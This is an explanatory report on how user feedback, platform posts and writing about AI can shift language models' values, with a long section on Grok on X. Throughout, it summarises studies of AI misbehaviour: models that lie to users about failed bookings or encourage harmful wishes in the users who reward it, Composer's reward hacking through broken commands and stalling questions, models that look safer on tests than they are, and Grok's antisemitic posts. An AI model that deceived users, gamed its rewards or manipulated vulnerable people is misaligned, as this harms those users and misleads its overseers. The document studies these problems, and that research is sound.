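Misrepresentation and populism rose in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. The other faults depended much more on who was judging. Some of the increases involve very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation, for example, rose by 40%, from nine pitches in 1,024 to 13. Qwen's excess win rate in sales was only half a point, so greater success and greater dishonesty did not always go together.

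Llama started with almost five times as much disinformation as Qwen, but the two were close after training. Both may have moved towards the amount of embellishment this audience liked, but two models are too few to establish this.

The flagged faults also varied in seriousness. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Human reviewers who checked 100 messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but the model had missed several cases of encouraging harmful behaviour.

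The simulated users judged the two messages without the source article, so they had little chance to punish a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication. They tested one of their results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This was close to the simulated result, so the simulation was a good guide to which product descriptions people prefer, but the test didn't cover whether people would reward a false news post. The models trained for just one round, so the experiment can't show whether disinformation would keep rising with more rounds.

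### Harming only the users who reward it

A model can behave well on average while treating a few users badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with Llama-3-8B, a small model from that year, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, simulated users talked to the latest version of the model and rated it, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings, so the feedback from each round shaped the model's outputs in the next.

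In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, people described harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging those wishes. The model had safety training and rarely gave such encouragement at first, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on this feedback.

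Most real people would presumably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users reward it, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give the rest appropriate answers. The descriptions of these vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences between the groups.

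Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, showed no difference between this model and the original. A fixed set of test questions can therefore miss value drift unless some of them imitate questions from the kinds of people who might reward bad answers.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix in data from standard safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so the model could appear safer than it was.

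The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini missed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about success. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as manipulation.

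Later work suggests that a broader reward model alone does not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that could distort a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They selected among the answers using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not reduce the share of distorting answers, and any increase was small.

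Targeting might be harder on a social platform than in a private chat, because bystanders also react to a reply and might object if it encouraged someone to take drugs. But the thread also gives the model evidence of who is likely to be reading. If nearly everyone in it shares a false belief, the model could earn approval by confirming that belief there and denying it elsewhere.

### When training and rating repeat

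Repeated training should correct some of these faults. Users rate the new version's replies, the developer retrains the reward model on those ratings, and any trick that users dislike should lose its high score. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how this correction can fail.

Ordinary training treats the reward model's scores as fixed, so the language model moves towards replies that the reward model overrates. Those replies then become the data for the next reward model. If the reward model is too simple to represent what users want, retraining may leave its errors in place or reinforce them, and the language model keeps producing replies that score too highly. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan call this *alignment collapse*.

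They derived what training would reward if it took account of the language model's effect on the next reward model. The effective reward for a reply is r + s, where r is its present score and s is its *steering effect*, meaning how training the reward model on that reply would change the scores the language model receives. In a simplified form,

s = −(r − U)·g²,

where U is the reply's true value to users and g measures how strongly its score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates a reply, r is greater than U and s is negative, so the reply loses some of its appeal. An underrated reply gains.

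The proposed fix, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds a multiple of s to the reward. Developers don't know U, so a practical version estimates s from how much a reply's score changed when the reward model was last retrained. Suppose an insulting reply's score fell from 0.9 to 0.7 while a careful reply's score rose from 0.5 to 0.6. Ordinary training still favours the insult, by 0.7 to 0.6. Adding each score's latest change gives 0.5 for the insult and 0.7 for the careful reply, so training favours the careful reply instead.

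In a small simulation with a known target, ordinary training approached the target and then drifted away. The corrected method reached it, but that version of the method had access to the true values. Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too limited to represent those values, and a larger reward model could substantially improve ordinary training.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan also ran 500 rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using another Llama model in place of human raters. They compared the results on 817 questions from a test of truthfulness. When the correction had access to the simulated raters' true preferences, a judge model chose its answers over those from ordinary training in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The practical version won 55% of its untied comparisons, but nearly half of all its comparisons were ties. These results support the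 correction but don't by themselves show that ordinary training had collapsed.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes another experiment, which ran four rounds of training. A large, fixed reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models were trained on its preferences. *Overoptimisation*, in which a language model scores higher on the learned reward without the raters preferring its outputs more, tended to shrink from round to round. Pooling the ratings from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, but some overoptimisation remained and most methods gained little after the third round.

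The amount of old data kept may explain part of the disagreement. The reward model in Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's small simulation trained on only the latest 50 examples, while the best method in Wolf and colleagues' experiment kept all the old data. In Hardt's theory of models that train on their own text, keeping old data preserved old errors. An old rating of a bad reply, however, remains useful evidence against that reply as long as users' tastes stay the same.

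Wolf and colleagues also found it safer to start each round from the original fine-tuned model than from the latest version. Models that continued from the latest version often failed to recover from early mistakes. A developer who trains each release from the last could therefore carry a fault forward even after the reward model has stopped rewarding it.

Neither approach addresses misguided approval. If users prefer flattery, U is high for flattering replies, and a more accurate reward model will reward flattery more reliably. Both experiments also assumed that raters' preferences never change. If a model could shift those preferences, training it to anticipate future ratings might lead it to do so. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, training a recommender to maximize long-term engagement had this effect.

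### Loops within a conversation

Reactions that appear in a model's input can also change what it writes, without any retraining. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to increase engagement on Twitter. The model looks up its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Tests that ask a model isolated questions can miss this behaviour, because it develops over several rounds of posts and reactions.

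Sharma and colleagues found signs of a similar loop in private chats. They analysed AI-written summaries of 7,200 conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, and in most of them the potential for distortion grew as the conversation continued. The user sought confirmation, the model supplied it, and the user's belief became more elaborate. Conversations about moral judgements or personal decisions were more often stable. Users tended to return for another verdict or script without the content becoming more extreme.

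If such a loop ran in a public thread and users liked the most extreme replies, the developer might later train on those replies as successful examples.

### When reactions remove faults

OpenAI described users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals it was monitoring when it recognised the problem with GPT-4o.

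The clearest benefits come from programming. The coding tool Cursor suggests code as people type, and its developer trained the model that makes these suggestions on whether users accepted or rejected them. The developer reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and that the model had mostly stopped making suggestions people would have rejected.

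Cursor went further with Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. The company says it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. This is a repeated loop between a language model's outputs and its users' feedback, and it runs far faster than the release schedules of general chatbots. According to a summary by the developer news site daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of Composer 1.5's edits, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

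Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings without doing better work. It issued broken commands that escaped a penalty, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. So even in programming, the developer has to watch for reward hacking and correct the reward.

Programmers can run the code a model suggests and often discover mistakes soon after accepting it, so their decision to keep an edit reflects more than a first impression. Readers can like a post about rent control within seconds, but they may wait years to learn whether its prediction was right.

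## What does a model absorb from a platform's posts, including posts about itself?

Even if a developer never trains on users' reactions, a platform's text can change a model in three ways. The model may pick up the tone and quality of the posts, relearn its own earlier output, and learn how an AI is likely to behave from what people write about AI. The experiments on these effects mostly used small models and tested the effect of training data alone.

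### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens to a model that continues its training on popular posts. They built two sets of about 1.2 million tokens each from a million public Twitter posts. The "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens that had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens that had no reactions.

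Xing and colleagues continued the pretraining of four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on either the junk set or the control set, and then retrained them to follow instructions. In general, the models trained on junk did worse than the control models at reasoning and at finding information in long texts, and were more likely to follow harmful instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely.

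| Test (scores from 0 to 100) | Before training on posts | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts, overall | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score for harmful instructions | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about what to do in particular situations. Even the control posts raised the psychopathy score from 2 to 40, so much of the increase came from training on posts at all, popular or not. The score also did not rise steadily with the share of junk, since it was 29 when half the posts were junk, lower than when none were. The reasoning score is better evidence because it fell steadily as the share of junk grew.

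Junk posts were both shorter and more popular than control posts, so Xing and colleagues tested the two properties separately. Popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, and shortness alone by 10. But shortness raised the risk score for harmful instructions by 28.6 points, while popularity raised it by only 6.4. On this evidence, selecting posts by likes would damage a model's reasoning more than its safety.

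In another version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by content and counted conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. This junk did less damage. The reasoning score was 67.7 after junk and 76.6 after the better posts, while the risk score was about 84 in both cases.

Later training repaired only part of the damage from short, popular posts. Xing and colleagues gave the model ten times as many instruction examples as before, totaling almost five times as many tokens as the posts. It still scored 17 points worse than it originally had on both the science questions and harmful instructions. Further pretraining on ordinary web text helped less.

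Xing and colleagues argue that this is more than "garbage in, garbage out", because popularity isn't a measure of quality. A developer who filtered posts only for quality could still let the harmful ones through. A more serious limitation is that the models trained only on posts at this stage. When junk made up 20% of the posts, the reasoning score was 71.2, almost the same as with none. A developer who mixes posts into trillions of tokens of other text should see much less damage, unless they save the posts for a late stage of training.

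### The model's own words

A platform's posts also include text that earlier versions of the model wrote. *Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety in a model that trains repeatedly on model-generated text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who coined the term, trained a small language model on its own output over several generations and found that its output resembled the original human text less and less. Rare material disappears first. If one post in 1,000 expresses a particular view, a random sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained on that sample may never express the view.

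Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models don't collapse if developers keep the original human data and add each generation's output to it, instead of replacing the old data. But Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* that fresh human data slowed the effects of the loop but could not cancel them in models they trained from scratch.

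The share of model-written text in the training data strongly affects how much quality and variety decline. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained 20 generations of small models on text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. With ordinary tweets, quality and variety barely changed when models wrote one in 16 of the posts added in each generation. Both fell noticeably at one in four, and the declines levelled off once models wrote half.

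A model can keep its quality and variety while its opinions change, so these results don't settle whether its values drift. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when a bias grows. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the likeliest label will label everyone a nurse, so the photographs it labels will raise the share of "nurse" labels in the next training set. If the model instead picks labels at random, in the same proportions as its training data, it will choose "nurse" two-thirds of the time and leave the mix unchanged.

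Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the growth of a bias. In each round, people add m examples to the data and the model adds k. Let δ be the most that the model's output can differ from its training data on the bias in question. If δ doesn't rise as the data grow, the gap between the model and the human data never exceeds

δ·(m + k)/m.

In the rent-control example, suppose the model leads with the drawbacks two percentage points more often than its training text does. If it writes 80% of the new text, its bias cannot exceed 10 points, however many rounds follow. If it writes 1%, the limit is just over two points.

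Their experiments mostly fitted this account. In one, a model labelled photographs of people doing various activities, and about 70% of the people were women. The first version applied the label "female" 90% of the time, so δ was large. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, that figure had risen to 97%.

In another experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds, and an automatic classifier counted the toxic completions. When the model sampled its words, the toxic share was 14.5% at both the beginning and the end. When it searched for the most likely text instead, the toxic share fell by three percentage points, because the model had started out less toxic than the human text and moved further away from it. Its writing also became more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetition in these texts, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted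 limit.

Chatbots normally sample their words, but training on approval concentrates their answers on whatever people like, as in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. This could move a chatbot towards the less stable case.

### Political slant over generations

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political slant through ten generations of GPT-2. They first trained the model on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of the articles, and each later generation trained only on the previous one's output. A classifier trained on other news articles labelled each output as left, centre or right.

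The right-leaning share of the output was 47% before this training, 54% after training on the balanced human articles, and 68% at its peak in the sixth generation. Including 10% of the real articles in each round brought the share down to 42% by the tenth generation, and keeping all the earlier data brought it to 43%.

Two features of the design make it hard to generalize the rise to a deployed model. GPT-2 always produced the most likely continuation, which Taori and Hashimoto found less stable. Its text was also largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and a classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text reliably.

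In another run, the researchers started with only centrist articles. Keeping 10% of them in each round preserved the quality of the text, but the centrist share of the output still rose from 73% to 88%. Wang, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that bias can grow without collapse. However, every human article in this run was centrist, so the model's output was also becoming more like the human articles. The 2025 version of *Bias Amplification* argues the same point with simulations in which bias grows even without sampling errors, the main cause of collapse.

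Retraining can also weaken or reverse a slant. Kovač and colleagues trained 20 generations of models on tweets by American senators, with different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets, and had a larger language model rate the political lean of the output. The most one-sided mixtures led to more moderate output over time, because neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. Output from a moderately left-wing mixture moved further left, and output from a moderately right-wing mixture came to lean left. GPT-2 had drifted to the right, so the direction probably depends on the particular models and text.

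Kovač and colleagues also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together. The properties of the human tweets helped predict how the generated tweets would change, but rarely how the generated Wikipedia text would. Only three of the 21 statistically significant links were between different sources. This test covered quality and variety. If opinions behave the same way, training on a platform's posts would change what a model writes on that platform more than what it writes elsewhere.

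### Adding users who leave

None of these experiments included users. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added simulated users in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, creating a sampling loop in which people whom the model serves badly supply less and less of its data. In the main experiments, the researchers set this decline themselves by steadily reducing the disadvantaged group's share of requests each round.

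In one task, models continued American news articles as left-leaning articles became a smaller share of the requests. Wang, Cai and colleagues measured *preference bias* as the share of continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning, using 1,000 test articles balanced between left and right. For Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose from 56% to 71% over three rounds of training on its own output, with each version built on the last. Training it on human articles with the same shift in mix raised the share to only 60%. Most of the rise therefore came from the model's own text, and a smaller part from the loss of left-leaning requests.

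When the researchers started each round from the original model, the figure after three rounds was 65%. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that building each version on the last makes early mistakes harder to undo.

Wang, Cai and colleagues measured *disparate bias* in mathematics as the difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems. This difference shrank over the rounds, but overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller difference may not be much of an improvement.

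Keeping all the earlier data slowed the growth of political bias but did not reverse it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the same method had reduced the right-leaning share to below its starting point. On the news task, it worked better to generate several continuations of each article, select those that were fluent and close to the human original, and take more of them from the shrinking group.

### What people write about AI

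Users also write about AI. If many of them describe AIs that lie and seek power, a model that has learned to continue such text might act that way when its prompt describes it as an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in the amount and kind of text about AI in their training data. For two of them, the researchers used other language models to write millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves well in one model's set of documents and badly in the other's, and each set made up about 1% of that model's training data.

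The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The prompt stated before each question that the model was an AI assistant. The "misaligned" action would help an AI pursue a wide range of its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving its developers. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

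Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The researchers based their documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions test whether the effect spreads to new situations.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
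|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. This may be because many of the added documents showed an AI considering the misaligned action and explaining why it was wrong. A model trained without text about AI would have seen few such situations.

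The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, and 45% and 51% are both close to that. The extra documents about misaligned AIs also did not change the results on the textbook questions. Guessing cannot explain the fall to 9%, and the fall to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model had not merely memorised the right answers.

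Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, using 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank but did not disappear. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included good examples.

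The model whose training data included bad examples ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The result counts against the simple theory that more writing about bad AIs produces worse AIs.

When the good examples appeared only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the finished model scored within two points of one that had seen them throughout.

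Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a crude test and that their models are far less capable than leading ones. They also trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to random variation in training.

### Does later training outweigh the text?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has an interest in this question because some readers worried that its scenario about misaligned AI would help bring such AI about. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that later training matters much more than anything in the pretraining text. Claude, for example, behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and very little like science-fiction robots. The group also expects training on hard math and coding problems to become a larger influence on models' goals. Tice and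 colleagues' models had no such training, so their results can't rule this out.

The AI Futures Project also describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that is closer to a model reading about itself. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented articles saying that Claude constantly reward hacks, and another on articles saying that it never does. The first version was more likely to cheat on a difficult task, but nearly all the additional cheating disappeared after further training that addressed the model's behaviour.

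Safety training can miss some situations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models in which reward hacking had led to wider misbehaviour. Standard safety training made a model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general removed the problem. This suggests that training documents can matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover.

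### When a scandal becomes training data

No published experiment has trained a model on the public's reaction to its own misbehaviour, so this part is inference. Suppose the platform's model answers the question about rent control by insulting tenants, and users write 100,000 posts about the answer. How those posts affect the next version depends partly on which stage of training the developer uses them in.

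The posts should have a tiny effect in pretraining. At 40 tokens each, they contain 4 million tokens, which is 0.00004% of a 10-trillion-token training set. The share in Tice and colleagues' experiment was 1%, or 25,000 times larger. If the developer put the posts into a final training stage of a billion tokens, they would make up 0.4% of that stage, which is much closer to 1%, though still far less text in total than Tice and colleagues used. A developer who trains on recent posts late in the process, to keep the model up to date, would therefore run more risk than one who mixes them into the rest of the training data.

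The posts could also affect the model in several ways at once. Many would be short and popular, like the posts that damaged reasoning in Xing and colleagues' experiment. Many would quote the insult, so the model's words could return as training data even if the developer excluded everything the model itself had posted. They would also name the model, as the invented articles about Claude did. The AI Futures Project mentions, but does not test, one expert's view that text about a specific model is more concerning than text about AI in general, and that this may be one reason unwanted Grok personalities have been hard to remove.

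Most of these posts would condemn the insult, but they may not have the same effect as Tice and colleagues' good examples, which showed an AI making the right choice. A post that only repeats the insult and expresses disgust is more like their bad examples. Those did little harm, and later training more than made up for it. If the developer knows about the insult and trains against it, the next version may well be no worse for reading about it. The risk is greater for behaviour the developer doesn't think to train against, such as the same contempt for tenants in a task where nobody asks about rent control.

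## What is known about Grok on X, and what can outsiders check?

Grok has answered people in public on X since March 2025, which makes it the closest existing system to a closed loop. One company controls the channels for training data, feedback and outputs. Musk merged xAI with X and later folded the combined company into SpaceX (Deutscher 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). SpaceX has also bought Cursor, which gives it Cursor's fast feedback loop, but only for code.

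New versions of Grok arrive every few months. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, Grok 4.1 in November, Grok 4.3 on 30 April 2026, Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. According to *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), Grok 4.3 was answering everyone who tagged Grok on X when that study collected its data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company pitched Grok 4.5 more as a coding and office tool than as a consumer chatbot. If so, programmers' needs may now shape new versions more than X users' reactions do.

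### What Grok posts, and who sees it

Three research teams have collected large samples of Grok's public replies. Migliarini and colleagues' sample covers seven months of 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers the first 12 weeks after Grok arrived on X, and *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) covers three months from mid-August.

During those three months, Grok posted an average of about 13,000 replies an hour, or roughly 314,000 a day. It answered about 62% of the posts that tagged it. In the last week of August, Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts tagging Grok, almost twice the usual rate. Grok's account had just posted a marketing video that drew 78 million views, which may explain the rise.

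In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 80% of requests to Grok were replies within existing threads. The typical request came five hours after a thread began, and Grok usually answered within three minutes. In more than half of the requests, users asked for information or a fact-check, and 38% of the exchanges touched on politics. Mei and colleagues found that users sought support for their own side of an argument in 19% of requests, and that 13.5% of the exchanges were debates with Grok. The most common topics in Migliarini and colleagues' collection included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent, and Grok picked Peter Obi.

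Few people see a typical reply.

| Study | Period in 2025 | Sample | Engagement with Grok's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May | 169,137 requests and replies | Median of 44 views and no likes |
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November | 41,735 exchanges | Median of 20 views and no likes after 48 hours; mean of 0.78 likes |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October | 182,707 threads | Mean of 39 likes |

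The two averages for likes differ by a factor of 50. Migliarini and colleagues warn that their method may favour busy or controversial threads. A few very popular replies can also raise an average greatly. Mei and colleagues sampled across the day in proportion to how much people used Grok, so their figure is a better guide to an ordinary reply.

Grok's posts got fewer likes and replies than other users' posts, even in the busier threads. After adjusting for differences between threads, Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's posts got 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies.

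The number of regular Grok users is harder to estimate. In Bobek and colleagues' data, 77% of users tagged Grok only once. But a random sample misses most of each person's posts, so some regular users will appear to have tagged it only once.

Grok's own words are a small part of what its developer could train on. If its replies average 60 tokens, a year of them at the 2025 rate comes to about 7 billion tokens, or 0.07% of a 10-trillion-token training set. At that share, under Taori and Hashimoto's limit, any bias would stay almost exactly at its original size. This calculation leaves out what people write about Grok and assumes that the developer spreads the replies across all of pretraining. Users also quote Grok's earlier posts to win arguments, so some of its text reappears under their names.

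Reactions are a more plausible route. A quarter of Grok's replies get at least one like, whereas about one in a thousand of Meta AI's replies got a heart. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million replies, and Grok posts that many in just over three days. The developer would have plenty of reactions to train on if it wanted them.

### What the company has said about training

SpaceXAI's August summary lists X posts as training text. On 21 June 2025, Musk asked X users to reply to him with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code behind X's feed, include the request in their record of the company's statements. Musk also wrote that day that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, then retrain on the result.

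It isn't publicly known whether xAI trained on the replies to Musk's request. If it did, and Grok became more likely to make politically incorrect claims, that change would be deliberate rather than value drift, because Musk had announced the aim. Side effects could still count as drift. People who answer such a request aren't typical even of X's users, so a model trained on their posts might also pick up their tone or their views on subjects Musk never mentioned.

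There is less evidence about feedback, and nothing public confirms that xAI has used likes or ratings as a reward for Grok. In the nearest documented case, xAI quietly released Grok 4.1 between 1 and 14 November 2025 and tested it against the previous version in live traffic, where it was preferred 64.78% of the time, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X rolls out Grok 4.1 model, end-to-end encrypted Chat*.

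If the company releases whichever candidate users prefer, such a test can act as an outer loop, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, even though it doesn't train the model. One choice between two candidates is weak selection compared with training on millions of likes. Selection could matter more if the company compares many candidates before every release.

### The failures of 2025

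Grok's best-known failures began suddenly and ended within hours or days. If the platform were gradually changing Grok's values, the change should appear with a new version and last at least until the next one.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, was a precedent. Users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

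On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt that morning without authorisation, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. If xAI's account is right, users' posts and reactions played no part in the failure. An edited prompt would also explain why the same subject came up in unrelated threads all at once. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock.

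Users played a much larger part in the July failure. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". At the time, its published prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Many observers blamed that line, and xAI removed it. Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update that had reactivated some old instructions for about 16 hours, including ones to match the tone and context of a post, to reply like a human and to be engaging. It said these had led Grok to copy extremist views from the threads it was answering. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that the underlying language model had not changed.

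This resembles a closed loop, but it happens within a thread and without retraining. Rewarding a model for likes could also teach it to be engaging, but here an instruction alone did so overnight.

xAI's experiments are fairly good evidence about what set off the posts. They are weaker evidence that the model's training played no part, because another model given the same instructions might have refused. Outsiders can't check, since they have neither that version of the bot nor everything it received as input.

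Deleted posts make Grok even harder to check. Migliarini and colleagues' dataset covers July 2025, but someone relying on it alone would not learn of that month's failure. The researchers' automatic screening flagged only 366 of Grok's replies, about 0.09% of the total, mostly for swearing, and found no threats, identity attacks or severe toxicity. They warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them. They had also halved their sampling rate in July while adjusting their software.

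A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI explained another problem, in the newly released Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. Grok's own output had come back to it within days through other people's posts, again without retraining. xAI also said that when users asked for the model's opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said, to align its answer with theirs.

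The company responded by changing the system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that tells the model to reject any vulgar earlier posts by Grok that turn up in a search. The prompt also tells the model to "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one" when search results are about Grok.

That instruction works only while the problem is absent from the model's weights. If a later version learned the nickname "MechaHitler" in pretraining, the name would be part of its learned identity, and the prompt would steer the model towards it.

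### Slant and accuracy in 2026

Grok also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, whose text outsiders can measure for political slant. It began in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the chance that the writer supported conservatives at almost zero for the Wikipedia sentence and over 99.9999% for the Grokipedia sentence. The second figure seems too high for a description that DeWine's supporters and opponents might both accept.

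Broader comparisons suggest a smaller difference. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which examines 1,394 pairs of articles, cites earlier work in which both encyclopedias' framings mostly leaned left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. The two differ most on political and controversial subjects. The paper suggests that Grokipedia's developers may have paid particular attention to these subjects, which would make the slant deliberate.

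Grokipedia's slant is weak evidence of drift on X, because a single measurement can't show change and the encyclopedia is a separate product with its own instructions. Grokipedia may matter more as training data. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its framing can reach models unconnected to X. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* reports that Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since around April 2026, so their corrections are unlikely to help at present. On Wikipedia, articles that editors revise more often show less bias.

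A better test for drift is to ask different versions the same questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. In each of the 250 conversations per model, the user claimed one of five political identities. A judge model scored Grok's stance whenever it took one.

| User's stated identity | Grok 3: turns with a stance | Grok 3: mean score | Grok 4.3: turns with a stance | Grok 4.3: mean score |
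|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | None | 7% | 3.30 |

Grok 3's stance depended heavily on how liberal the user claimed to be, but Grok 4.3's depended on it much less. If Grok had been learning to please its users, one might have expected this dependence to grow. Mei and colleagues likewise saw little sycophancy in Grok's public replies and noticed that it often stood by its answers when users objected.

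The comparison has serious limits. It covers only one issue, and Grok took a stance in fewer than a third of the turns shown. The February conversations came from an archive and were not part of the study's preregistered plan. The change could have happened at any of several releases between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, and the company could have made it on purpose.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* argues that a model's measured political stance can also depend on how researchers construct their prompts. If two studies test different versions of Grok with different prompts, their results could therefore suggest a shift that didn't happen.

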